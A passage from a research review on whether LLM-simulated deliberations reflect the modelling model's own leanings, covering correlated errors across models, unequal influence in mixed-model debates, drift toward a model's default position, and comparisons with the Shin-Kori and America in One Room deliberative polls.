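The figures come from sentence pairs and exam questions that have an answer key, so they apply only by analogy to value questions without one, such as whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Models might be more or less alike on values than on facts, and an effective number of 2.18 for judging sentences doesn't show which.

Li and colleagues had 32 models label 1,000 online comments as toxic or not, a judgment that depends partly on taste and values. They compared the share of models that labeled each comment toxic with the share of human raters who did. The full panel's share came about as close to the human share as that of 1.5 randomly drawn raters would.

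In one test in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 20 models scored how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the gaps between their scores and a human's had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of that correlation may come from the human scores. If the person who scored a résumé was unusually harsh, every model looks too generous on that résumé, so their errors are correlated even if the models have nothing in common. This matters more for questions that have less of a right answer.

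Models also agree with each other on matters of taste more than people do, and the gap has grown. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that models and human readers picked out of documents. When each picked 14 sentences from a typical 70-sentence document, two readers had 4.1 picks in common and two models had 8.7. After correction for the overlap expected from sentence position and length, two models from 2024 agreed 1.4 times as much as two readers did, and two models from 2026 agreed 4.4 times as much.

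*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) comes closest to testing a simulated public. It had six models from four families answer 60 opinion questions as randomly sampled people from each of 12 countries, and compared the results with real answers from the World Values Survey and Pew's global surveys. The study tests how well the models reproduce the share of a population that holds a view, which a simulated deliberation also reports. Of the variance in the models' errors, 58% was common to all six. Averaging the six removes at most the other 42%, so the ensemble's typical error would still be about three quarters of a single model's. The effective number of models was therefore about 1.7 (1/0.58). The personas did not deliberate and were specified only by country, but the result is similar to those from tasks with answer keys.

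### Seating different models in one discussion

Mixed discussions have an attraction that averaging lacks. An agent may hear an argument that its own model would never have produced, and real groups contain people who reason differently. But a mixed discussion gives each model an unknown weight. For two models, the outcome is closer to

h + c + w_A d_A + w_B d_B

where the weights w_A and w_B add up to 1 and depend on how readily each model gives way. In the earlier example, separate runs ended at 54% on model A and 46% on model B, and averaged 50%. If B's agents do nearly all the conceding, so that w_A is 0.9, the mixed room ends at about 53%.

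*Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) shows how unequal the models' influence can be. Pairs of models drawn from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The study used the posts on which human commenters disagreed most. A verdict could blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information.

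In one format, the two models answered at the same time, read each other's reasoning and answered again, for up to four rounds. GPT-4.1 and Claude initially disagreed on 33.9% of the posts. Claude changed its verdict on 28.2% of all posts, or about five in every six disagreements, while GPT-4.1 changed on 3.1%. Against Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on six posts out of 1,000, while Gemini changed on 412. The two reached agreement after an initial split on 290 posts, and on at least 284 of them they must have settled on GPT-4.1's initial verdict. Claude and Gemini changed at nearly the same rate when they debated each other (34.1% and 33.3%).

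This matters because GPT-4.1 cleared the poster and blamed the other party on 79 to 85% of posts in the first round, while Claude and Gemini did so on 51 to 56%. Averaging the models' verdicts would have given a rate between these. In the debate, the joint verdict mostly matched GPT-4.1's view of who was at fault, because GPT-4.1 held to its verdicts. After switching, Claude and Gemini also used some of its reasons, often citing personal autonomy and responsibility.

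When the models spoke in turn, each seeing the verdicts already given in that round, the pattern reversed and GPT-4.1 became the one that gave way. Nearly 90% of debates between Claude and GPT-4.1 ended in the first round when Claude went first, against about 40% when GPT-4.1 did. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate that one earlier verdict in the same round multiplied the odds of a model choosing that verdict by 8.7 for GPT-4.1, 5.2 for Gemini and only 1.05 for Claude. When all three models debated, with GPT-4.1 first and Claude last, over 70% of posts ended with the poster cleared. That effect disappeared when Claude went second.

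The same model can dominate a group of models from different developers or defer to it, depending on a setup choice that seems minor. The instructions matter too. When the prompt gave more weight to reaching consensus, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict five times as often against Claude and eighteen times as often against Gemini. Each experiment ran only once, the models are now well out of date, and none of them had a persona, so these weights are not a reliable guide to a current simulation, and a team would have to measure its own.

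Differences in ability between models may add to the problem. In debates that Yang and colleagues staged between pairs of models, final decisions shifted most when a weak model faced a strong one. The weak Qwen3-1.7B paired with GLM-5.1 gained 32 points of accuracy between the first and last rounds, while evenly matched pairs gained 5 points or less. This evidence is only suggestive, because the software counted unreadable answers as votes for the first option and didn't record how often that happened. On a factual task, it helps if the stronger model wins, but on a question of value, arguing better doesn't make a model more likely to be right about what citizens want.

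The number of agents each model plays probably also matters. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of 50 agents, all running on one model. One agent at a time learned what the others thought and picked a side. Gemma 3 27B groups that started evenly split between going by gender self-identification and going by biological sex always settled on self-identification. When 45 of the 50 agents started in favor of biological sex, virtually every group stayed there, against the model's own leaning. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, the groups settled on renewables wherever they started. If mixed groups behave the same way, a model that plays most of the agents could determine the result on some questions before any discussion. Visibility may matter too, since some models draw most of the attention in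 mixed simulations.

A team that mixes models from several developers in one deliberation can make each model's influence easier to separate by rotating which model plays which persona, which speaks first and how many seats each gets. It should also run the same deliberation separately on each model. If the mixed result differs from the plain average of the separate runs by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from how the models influenced one another.

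### Finding the questions on which models split

Ensembles are better at flagging doubtful answers than at correcting them. In Kohli's test, the panel was right on 90.9% of the 319 sentence pairs where all nine models agreed, and on 63.1% of the 681 where at least one disagreed. Checking for disagreement takes no extra work and needs no human data.

Zerhoudi tested whether the same signal works for opinions. He counted an estimate as invalid if the six-model average missed the real survey figure by more than ten percentage points, then measured the chance that an invalid estimate showed more disagreement among the models than a valid one. A score of 0.5 means disagreement is no better than guessing at identifying invalid estimates, and 1 means it identifies them perfectly. The score was 0.71 for estimates of the share of one country's people who hold a view, and 0.87 for estimates of the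 difference between two countries.

Disagreement between models is better at revealing errors in the difference between two groups than in either group's level, because part of the error the models share cancels out. About 65% of the error that all six models had in common was also the same in every country. If the models overstate support for some policy by 15 points in both Kenya and Japan, the gap between Kenya and Japan is still correct. The models more often differ on the error that remains, so their disagreement can reveal it. In a simulated deliberation, the difference between two groups of citizens may therefore be more trustworthy than either group's level of support. The change from the first poll to the last is riskier to rely on, because subtracting the first poll removes a leaning that affects both polls equally, but not one that builds up while the agents talk.

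Disagreement between models is still a crude flag. Zerhoudi imagined giving human researchers the 20% of country comparisons with the most disagreement and trusting the models on the rest. The share of invalid comparisons, those wrong by over ten points, fell only from 63.7% to 54.8%, and these figures leave out the roughly half of comparisons where the data didn't allow a clear verdict. When he looked at average positions on a scale of answers instead of the share choosing each option, disagreement did no better than chance at finding the bad estimates of a single country.

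A panel's votes can agree consistently across runs without being accurate. Dooskin's panel, which took many votes from Gemini 3 Flash on each website test, was unanimous on 33 tests it had never been scored on. An earlier run had also been unanimous on 31 of those tests and had made the same call on all 31. The unanimous calls picked the real winners slightly less often than chance would predict, after adjusting for how often the new version of a page wins. With so few tests, that doesn't prove the panel had no skill, but the repeat run had made it look far more reliable than it was.

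A team that can run only ten human panels to check a hundred simulated deliberations should use most of them on questions where the models disagree. It should use the others on questions drawn at random from those where every model agreed, because any error that all the models share will be among these questions.

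## Measuring the model's own position and how far agents drift towards it

Researchers can test one model on its own, without human data. They first ask it a question without assigning it a persona, which gives its default position, and then check whether the agents it plays move towards that position as they talk. If they do, the outcome may reflect the model more than the people the agents represent.

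### The test in four steps

1. Find the default position. Put the question to the model with no persona, or with a neutral one, in many wordings and many times over, and average the answers.
2. Give the model its personas, poll the agents, run the deliberation and poll them again.
3. Work out how much of the distance to the default position the agents covered.
4. Change the model's leaning, rerun the deliberation with the same personas, and see whether the outcome follows.

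Suppose the agents rate how serious a problem is from 0 to 10. A group of them starts at 8 and ends at 6, and the model's default position is 3. They have moved 2 points out of a possible 5, so they covered 40% of the distance. With S for the start, E for the end and D for the default position,

drift = (S − E) / (S − D)

A drift of 0% means the agents stayed where they were, 100% means they reached the default position, and a negative figure means they moved away from it. The measure becomes unreliable when the agents start close to the default position. If they start at 3.5 and end at 2.5, with the default at 3, a one-point movement counts as 200%, so researchers should always report the movement in points as well.

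Researchers can test whether the model's default position causes the drift by retraining the model to change that position. Suppose retraining moves the default from 3 to 7 and leaves the agents' starting point at 8. If the agents still move 40% of the way to the default, they should end at 8 − 0.4 × (8 − 7) = 7.6. If they end at 6 again, the default position didn't cause the drift. Retraining will usually move the starting point too, so researchers have to poll the agents again before the rerun.

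### Drift in simulated political debates

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) ran a version of this test on models now several generations old. They tracked agents' positions relative to a neutral agent's, though they didn't calculate a percentage. They then retrained a model to see what would change.

The researchers chose gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, the problems whose seriousness Republicans and Democrats disagreed about most in a 2023 Pew survey. The model wrote life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats from a prompt that gave each party's views on all four topics. The neutral agent's entire persona was "You are an American", so they took its answers to reflect the model's own leaning.

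In the main experiment, a Republican, a Democrat and the neutral agent took turns to speak. Before the debate and after every round, each agent rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. The ratings never entered the transcript, so no agent could see its own earlier ratings or anyone else's. Taubenfeld and colleagues ran each debate 40 times with different partisans and averaged the results. The main results come from GPT-3.5. Two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B, behaved similarly.

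The neutral agent hardly moved, while the partisans drifted towards it. On three of the topics its position was closer to the Democrat's, so the Republican moved the most. On illegal immigration it sat between the two, and both partisans moved towards the middle. Most of the movement came in the first round, and there was little after the third.

The partisans still drifted in the same direction when the researchers removed the neutral agent from the debate, so the drift did not depend on its arguments. They also did so when the debate contained only members of one party. Pairs of Republicans became more moderate as they talked, whereas like-minded people tend to become more polarised. Taubenfeld and colleagues contrast this with a study in England, where that happened in groups of Labour or Conservative supporters.

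They then changed the model's leaning, using Mistral 7B because its weights are public. They wrote 10 questions about politics, had the model write 90 more in the same style, and put all 100 to an agent with a partisan persona. The agent answered each question 20 times, and training the model on these 2,000 answers took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. After this training, they reran the debates with the original personas. When the model had been trained on a Republican agent's answers, every agent, including the Democrat, rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious. Training on a Democratic agent's answers had the opposite effect.

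### Why retraining supports a causal claim

Agents might drift towards the model's default position for reasons other than the model's own values. They might be compromising with each other, which looks the same when the default lies between their positions, as it did on illegal immigration. The same-party debates count against this explanation, because two Republicans who compromised with each other would still end up with a Republican position.

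Agents might also drift towards the model's default position because that side has better arguments. For example, the text that models learn from contains a great deal of evidence that climate change is serious. That evidence might lead a model to say so by default and lead its agents to the same view in discussion. The default position would then predict where the agents end up without causing it.

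Retraining changed the model's weights but not the personas, the debate format, the rating question or the evidence about the climate, so the weights must have caused the change in the agents' ratings. Any retraining can disturb a model in ways unrelated to politics, but the researchers trained in both directions, and a general disturbance wouldn't raise ratings after one kind of training and lower them after the other.

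The experiment shows that a leaning put into a model by training can reach agents whose personas oppose it, but it doesn't measure how much of the original drift came from the model's original leaning. The training answers also came from an agent that was already playing a partisan, so the model may have learned to bring that partisan's voice into every character without acquiring anything like an opinion. Whether it acquired one hardly matters for detecting a value imprint, because the outcome changed while the people it was supposed to represent stayed the same.

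### Less uniform results on newer models

*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) repeated the debates on five later models, including Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, with abortion in place of racism. A separate model rated each statement from 1 to 7, in case agents misreported their own attitudes. The neutral agent again tended to side with the Democrat, and the Republican again moved towards them. But when agents of the same party debated on Llama 3.2, their views hardened on some topics, so agents don't always drift towards the model's leaning.

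Their neutral agent was also a less reliable stand-in for the model. With Gemma 7B, it sometimes took more extreme positions than either partisan. The prompts instructed it to listen to both sides and the partisans to win it over, so anything it said after the opening round partly reflects those instructions.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), two copies of a model discussed a controversial topic for 20 turns without being assigned sides. Each copy had the neutral role of "discussant" and reported its stance on a scale of 1 to 5 after every turn. Each model settled at its own level. Grok 4.1 stayed on the supportive side, while Claude Haiku settled below the midpoint. No model kept moving toward more extreme positions.

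When Ko and Geiping assigned agents opposing sides and paired different models, Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents tended to soften their stance whichever side they had, and some GPT agents assigned to oppose a proposal came to support it. Grok agents kept a strong stance throughout. So drift measured in one model doesn't predict drift in another.

They also measured how far each model's replies moved towards its partner's. They converted the replies into lists of numbers that represent content and style, then applied the drift formula in many dimensions instead of one. On average, GPT-4.1 nano covered 67% of the distance to its partner and Claude Haiku covered 27%. Every model also moved in directions unrelated to its partner, by 73% to 89% of the distance to the partner. A rating on a single scale would miss this movement, although much of it may be style.

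### What happens when the persona is removed

The experiments by Jang and colleagues on current models put the idea of a single default position under more strain. Before any deliberation, they asked GPT-6-sol eight policy questions taken from two South Korean national surveys and gradually removed information from the personas. The gap between the simulated and the surveyed share choosing a position, averaged over the eight questions, was

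- 41 percentage points with no persona,
- 39 points when the prompt said only that the model was a South Korean citizen,
- 30 points with age, sex, education and region,
- 31 points with a full life story as well.

Personas help, but a 30-point error is still large, and adding life stories didn't reduce it on average. The demographic details didn't help the model reproduce differences between groups either. When one group in the survey favoured a position more than another, the full personas matched the direction of the difference in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. The details shifted everybody's answers, and on average the shift happened to bring them closer to the survey.

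Jang and colleagues then put agents in rooms of six, three on each side, for three rounds of debate. They also ran the same agents as sealed monologues. The table shows the percentage of agents that chose the first of the two positions, with GPT-6-sol as the model. It leaves out the question on flexible working because too few personas opposed it to fill a balanced room.

| First position | No persona | Full persona | After debate | After sealed monologue | Human survey |
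|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before growth | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 68 |
| Penalties before voluntary efforts | 18 | 43 | 42 | 33 | 54 |
| Climate adaptation before energy transition | 1 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 70 |
| Renewables before recycling technology | 100 | 12 | 25 | 24 | 51 |
| Childcare services before better curriculum | 100 | 79 | 93 | 97 | 58 |
| Tax benefits before cash support | 0 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 56 |
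| Easier home loans before housing quotas | 49 | 98 | 95 | 93 | 53 |

Every room started at 50%, and on six of the seven questions the agents ended near one extreme or at least well away from that. They ended in almost the same place whether or not they could hear one another. For five of the six models, the average difference between debates and monologues was less than half an agent per room. Other agents had some influence, mostly on the question about penalties, where the personas were most evenly divided.

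Unsteady answering alone doesn't explain the movement. When the researchers asked agents who hadn't spoken the same question again, 16% of those running on GPT-6-sol changed their answer, but the rooms stayed close to evenly split. The agents moved to one side only after writing their own arguments. Reading the transcripts wouldn't have revealed any of this, because two models that graded the exchanges scored the monologues at least as highly as the debates for reasoning, respect and concern for the common good.

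This fits what Taubenfeld and colleagues saw when they removed the neutral agent. But the rooms did not always move towards the model's default position. On climate adaptation, GPT-6-sol almost never chose adaptation without a persona, yet nearly every agent ended up choosing it. The drift formula gives (50 − 99) / (50 − 1), or −100%, which would mean that the agents moved away from the model's own view. On renewables and home loans, the rooms also ended on the side that most personas had chosen in the opening survey, rather than on the model's no-persona answer.

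The personas' opening answers were also far from the public's, so we can't conclude that the personas overcame the model's influence. With no persona, GPT-6-sol overstated support for renewables by 49 points, and with full personas it understated support by 39. On home loans, the no-persona answer was only 4 points from the survey, while the personas' answers were 45 points away. The model's idea of how a Korean citizen would answer seems to have pulled the groups, and asking the model without a persona doesn't measure that.

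A better version of the test would therefore use two reference points, the model's default position and the average answer of the personas before they talk. Even these may not be enough to predict where a room ends. On home loans, GPT-4.1-mini's default position was 0% and its personas averaged 23%, but its rooms ended between 63% and 72%, depending on how they started.

### Holding agents to their starting positions

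One way to reduce drift is to remind agents of their original position. Jang and colleagues added one line to each agent's first speaking prompt, naming the side it had chosen in the survey. The share of GPT-6-sol agents that changed sides over the three rounds fell from 48% to 0%. For the other five models, it fell from 40–49% to 1–15%. Having agents argue for their side in an opening speech worked about as well.

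This isn't much of a remedy, because agents who never change their minds aren't deliberating. The effect also depends on agents seeing their own earlier turns. In a separate run on GPT-6-sol, agents argued for an assigned side at the start, and none of them left it. When the researchers removed each agent's own turns from the transcript before polling it, 47% left their side. Removing the turns of another agent on the same side made no difference.

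There are several possible reasons. An agent may keep its answers consistent with what it has already written, it may be persuaded by its own arguments, or it may read the restated position as an instruction to obey. Jang and colleagues didn't separate them. Until somebody does, the size of the drift depends heavily on a line in the prompt, and a team could make drift almost disappear without reducing the model's influence on the opening positions at all. (Agents built from real participants in the Shin-Kori poll did finish closer to the real result with the reminder, mostly because they took the side they were told.)

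### How steady a model's own position is

All of these calculations assume that a model has a default position that can be expressed as a number. But researchers disagree about whether a model gives the same answer when the question changes slightly.

Large models answer questions about values more consistently than one might expect. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, asked models more than 8,000 questions in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They compared answers across paraphrases of a question, different questions on the same topic, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions. Large models were at least as consistent as the 165 people who answered some of the same questions. But the models were less consistent on controversial topics, which are the ones people deliberate about. Llama 3 was perfectly consistent on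 women's rights but almost as inconsistent on euthanasia as the measure allowed.

Models' answers to general questionnaires about values change more with the wording of the instructions than their choices in particular situations do. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire that asks how closely the respondent resembles various described people, and also had them choose between actions in concrete scenarios. Across five wordings of the instructions for each task, scores varied by 9.3% of their average on the questionnaire and 2.5% on the scenarios. For a deliberation on nuclear reactors, it is therefore safer to ask the model about the reactors than to infer its view from a values profile.

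Models' survey answers can also depend on details that no human respondent would notice. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) found that answers to World Values Survey items sometimes changed with the capital letter in "God" or the spelling of "organisation", and that models favoured "somewhat important" over "moderately important". To address this, it pooled results from 6 to 20 paraphrases of each item. Libovický's *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that scores also depend on whether the model reasons before answering and on whether researchers take its most likely answer or sample several. He recommends taking dozens of samples.

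Uncertainty about the default position makes the drift figure uncertain too. In the earlier example, agents moved from 8 to 6 with a default position of 3. If different wordings put the default anywhere between 2 and 4, the drift could be anything from 33% to 50%. For agents who moved from 5 to 4, the range would be 33% to 100%.

Discussion may move the default position as well. In *Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2024), a neutral copy of a model rated its agreement with statements on a scale from −10 to 10, then rated them again after following a debate between two other copies, one arguing for and one against. Across 14 combinations of model and language, the average shift after a fair debate ranged from 0.3 to 8.8 points, and in 13 of them it was larger than the shift from paraphrasing the question. A default position measured before the briefing may therefore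 be out of date by the end of the discussion, so researchers should measure it again after a neutral agent has read the same material.

A harder problem is that a model's preferences may not be coherent. Mazeika and colleagues, whose simulated assembly appeared earlier, concluded that models have coherent preferences because their choices between pairs of outcomes fit a consistent ranking. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* by taking 100 of the same outcomes and writing three weaker and three stronger versions of each. One set runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to a person feeling happier than ever before. A coherent model should choose intense happiness over an alternative at least as often as it chooses mild happiness over that alternative.

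In MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, models compared versions of an outcome arranged in a ladder from worst to best. When they compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. When they compared each version with a fixed alternative from outside the ladder, their preference for the version rose steadily from the bottom of the ladder to the top in only 59.5% of cases, according to the study's slides. For example, as the amount of happiness offered to a person increased, GLM-4.5 became less likely at two points on the ladder to choose that happiness over saving an alligator's life.

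The test is strict, since one dip anywhere on a seven-step ladder counts as failure, and small dips are likely where a model is close to indifferent. Still, scores varied a lot with settings that a simulation team might overlook. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4's score rose from 41.3% to 58.6%, and its smallest version's rose from 25.3% to 58.2%. Ajayi and colleagues found no steady improvement with model size. A team should measure the default position with the reasoning setting, language and answer format that its agents will use, and treat it as a range.

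### Changing the leaning and little else

The causal argument from retraining works best if the training changes only the model's leaning. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested the general abilities of their retrained models on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and problem-solving. The table shows each model's score and the neutral agent's rating of the seriousness of racism after Republican training. A higher setting let the training alter more of the model.

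| Version of Mistral 7B | Seriousness of racism (0–10) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.4 | 59.0% |
| Training setting 16 | 5.1 | 57.6% |
| Training setting 64 | 4.3 | 56.3% |
| Training setting 128 | 2.5 | 54.3% |
| Training setting 256 | 1.9 | 48.6% |
| With a second training stage | 0.4 | 57.0% |

The model's leaning changed steadily more with more training, which supports the causal case. But more training also did more damage. At the highest setting the model lost over ten points on the exam, and that loss could explain some of the change in its debates. The second stage avoided most of the damage by training the model to prefer one party's answers to the other's.

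A knowledge test can't detect when training on one topic changes a model's opinions on others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 dry, factually defensible answers to economics questions that leaned right or left. Its views moved in the matching direction on criminal justice, the environment and even everyday matters such as holidays and food, while its score on a mathematics test barely changed. Training on balanced economics answers also moved it somewhat to the right, so a balanced control group may have a leaning of its own.

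Surprisingly, the right-leaning training made the model say more extreme things in response to prompts probing hard-left views as well as hard-right ones. On Graham and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1 for extreme statements, its score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on the hard-right prompts and from 0.11 to 0.31 on the hard-left prompts. Part of the effect was a greater willingness to say extreme things of any kind. If agents in a retrained simulation became more heated, a researcher could easily attribute that to the new leaning alone.

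Fine-tuning sometimes has side effects that are hard to explain. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a Qwen model to support teams from coastal American states and another to support teams from the South. Both copies' political answers changed, and the researchers found no clear reason for the particular changes.

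Anyone who retrains a model for this test should therefore do so in both directions, include questions on which nothing should change, and compare the agents' movement with that in a rerun using only the original model. Changing the leaning by more than one method also helps. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to shift a model's political leaning while it is running, without retraining, by altering the output of selected attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words influence the next one. The shift held across paraphrased prompts. If retraining and this method move the simulated outcome in the same direction, the movement is less likely to be a side effect of either one.

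Both methods need access that the developers of closed models may not give. Altering attention heads requires a model's weights. Retraining was possible for some closed models through a paid service, but in May 2026 OpenAI told developers that existing active customers could start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027, according to the notice quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum.

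Researchers can still put examples in the prompt. When Graham and colleagues showed the original GPT-4.1 five of the training answers instead of retraining it, its views shifted in the same direction but by much less. But examples in a prompt work rather like another persona, so an agent that follows them may only be following instructions. The other option is to run the causal test on a model with public weights and assume that the closed model behaves similarly. That assumption is hard to justify because results differed between models in both Ko and Geiping's work and Jang and colleagues' work.

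### Leanings the test can miss

Drift measures movement, so it misses any influence that the model had before the discussion started. On Jang and colleagues' flexible-working question, GPT-6-sol gave the same answer practically every time, with or without a persona. The agents had no room to drift towards the model's position, and the formula would divide zero by zero. Reporting "no drift" there would be misleading, because the model had already determined the agents' answers. Studies therefore also need to report the distance between the personas' opening answers and the model's default position. A short distance doesn't prove an imprint, since real people may agree with the model, but it means that measuring drift can't rule one out.

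Explicit political labels can make this distance look larger than it is. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), personas with a stated ideology moved models far from their usual answers, and larger models tended to respond more strongly. Right-wing authoritarian personas moved every model in the intended direction, while left-wing libertarian personas had mixed effects on the smaller models' economic answers. The citizens in a simulated mini-public mostly come with only an age, an occupation and a home region, so a model that can play a committed partisan may still fall back on its own assumptions when it plays a 50-year-old electrician.

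The test also covers only the questions that researchers choose to include. Taubenfeld and colleagues chose four topics on which American parties were known to disagree. Leike's proposal would send a simulated mini-public millions of small questions about what a chatbot may say, and nobody has a list of the leanings that could matter there. A model might favour caution over frankness, or give more weight to a stranger's privacy than to a relative's worry, without leaning towards either political party. The simplest precaution is to measure the default position on a random sample of the actual questions instead of relying on a political questionnaire. Even then, a leaning that determines which considerations the agents raise could fail to show in any of the default answers.

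## Comparing simulated opinion change with real deliberative polls

The tests so far compare a model with other models or with altered versions of itself. They can show that the simulating model shapes an outcome, but measuring how far that outcome is from what a public would conclude requires results from people who deliberated on the same question. Two teams have made this comparison. Jang and colleagues simulated South Korea's Shin-Kori reactor poll. *Before You Poll with LLMs*, by Ahmed Wali and Hassaan Tayyab, used America in One Room, a weekend in 2019 when 526 registered US voters met to discuss national policy.

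### What a deliberative poll records

A deliberative poll records how people's opinions change as they study an issue, whereas an ordinary opinion poll records what people think at one moment. The organisers also keep the briefing, so researchers can give agents the same material or a shortened version. *DeliberationBench* (2026) also uses these polls as a baseline, but for judging how chatbots influence their users' views.

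The Shin-Kori poll was a thorough example. According to Participedia, a site that documents exercises in public participation, the organising committee surveyed 20,000 people and chose 500 of the 5,981 who were interested in taking part. Over 33 days they had 11 online lectures, access to experts and a 70-page sourcebook with a chapter from each side. Half the sourcebooks had the chapters in the opposite order. The 471 who stayed to the end spent the last three days at a forum, where they heard presentations from both sides and talked in groups of nine or ten.

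America in One Room also had the advantage of a control group. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization*, put the questions to people who didn't attend, so they could separate the effect of the weekend from the effect of that month's news. The changes were large enough to test a simulation against. Before the weekend, Democrats and Republicans were far apart on 26 of 49 policy proposals, and Stanford News (2021) reports that they moved closer on 22 of the 26.

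Participants' views can change a lot while the average barely moves. Among Shin-Kori participants who had picked a side, the share for resuming construction was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after the study materials and 59.2% after the forum. (Participedia's figure of 59.5% is the official final result.) But the share of the panel that had not picked a side fell from 35.8% at the start to 3.3% at the end. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation on Shin-Gori*, count about 130 undecided participants just before the forum and about 13 after it. For the share to stay at 59%, the people who made up their minds at the forum must have split roughly 59 to 41 on balance. In America in One Room, the average rating of the other party's supporters moved by only 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10, while the average participant's ratings moved by 2.09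 in one direction or the other.

### Six models on the Shin-Kori reactors

Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from records of the real opening survey, had them read a short briefing and then let them debate in groups of six. The table shows the percentage of agents who favoured resuming construction, among those who chose a side. The last two rows and the overall change column are calculated from their figures.

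| | Opening survey | After briefing | After debate | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | +2.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | −2.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | −24.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | +5.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | +1.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | −14.5 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | −46.0 |
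| Average of the models | 54.8 | 45.5 | 41.5 | −13.3 |
| Standard deviation of the models | 21.3 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 19.5 |

On five of the six models, the agents' opening answers differed from the panel's by more than chance would explain. The agents were better at identifying which groups were more supportive of nuclear power. Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points, each model picked the more supportive group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, although its figure for each group was off by 10 to 32 points on average. On the family and environment questions in the same paper, the personas got the direction right no more than half the time. The difference may be because only the Shin-Kori profiles included the person's party.

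The briefing moved the real panel slightly towards resuming. It moved the agents towards halting on every model except DeepSeek, by as much as 28 points. After the briefing, GPT-6-luna and Qwen were close enough to the panel that the remaining gap could be chance. A check of opinion levels alone at that point would have passed both models, even though their agents had moved in the opposite direction from the panel.

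The real panel's share did not change over three days of discussion, while the simulated debates moved the share by up to 18 points. All six models finished with a majority for halting, the opposite of what South Korean citizens recommended to their government. For every model, the sealed monologues finished within nine points of the debates.

Making agents choose a side also hid a failure, which appeared when Jang and colleagues repeated the question with the option of reserving judgment. At the start, the share of agents reserving judgment ranged from 11% (GPT-6-sol) to 67% (GPT-6-luna), compared with 35.8% of the panel. After the debate, none of the agents on those two models were undecided, while 27% of Claude-Haiku's still were. Counting all three answers, 13 to 29% of the agents would have had to change their final answer to match the panel, whereas two random samples of the same public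 would differ by about 3%.

The simulated deliberation was much simpler than the real one. Agents read two short summaries and had no moderators and no experts to question, so some of the error may come from the briefing. If the summary for halting was more persuasive than the summary for resuming, it would have pushed every model toward halting, and the result would look just like a leaning shared by all the models.

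### How the models came to agree on the wrong answer

The standard deviation across the six models fell from 21.3 points before the agents read or discussed anything to 6.6 points after the debate. A team without the human figures might take this convergence as a sign that deliberation had corrected the models' individual quirks.

The notation from the start shows where the error went. If h is the real panel's share and c the average error of these six models, the average squared error splits into two parts:

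average of (outcome for m − h)² = c² + average of d_m²

In the opening survey, c is 54.8 − 57.0 = −2.2, and the squared d terms average 379. The sum is 384, for a typical error of 19.6 points. After the debate, c is 41.5 − 59.2 = −17.7, and the squared d terms average 37. The sum is about 351, for a typical error of 18.7 points. The typical error hardly changed, but the part shared by all six models grew from about 1% of the squared error to about 90%. Swapping models can't detect the shared part, so it lost nearly all its power to detect error after the debate, the stage people would use as the verdict.

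Three models are the clearest examples. GPT-6-sol went from 47.0% to 44.2%, GPT-6-luna from 69.5% to 45.0%, and Qwen from 89.0% to 43.0%. A team comparing their final results would have found them within about two points of one another, but all three results were at least 14 points below the real panel.

Averaging the models would have given a good estimate of the panel's opinion before the deliberation but a poor one after it. The average opening share missed the panel's by only 2.2 points, partly by luck, since the models were widely scattered. The average final share looked precise, with a standard error of 2.7 points (6.6/√6), but it missed by more than six times that amount.

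The models' disagreement was still visible in how far opinions moved. Over the whole process, the resume share fell by 46.0 points on Qwen and rose by 5.9 on GPT-4.1-mini. Comparing only the change in opinion can also mislead. DeepSeek's agents came closest to reproducing the panel's overall change (+1.9 points against +2.2), but they finished further from the panel's verdict than any other model's agents because they had started 28 points too low.

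### Remembered outcomes and discounted peers

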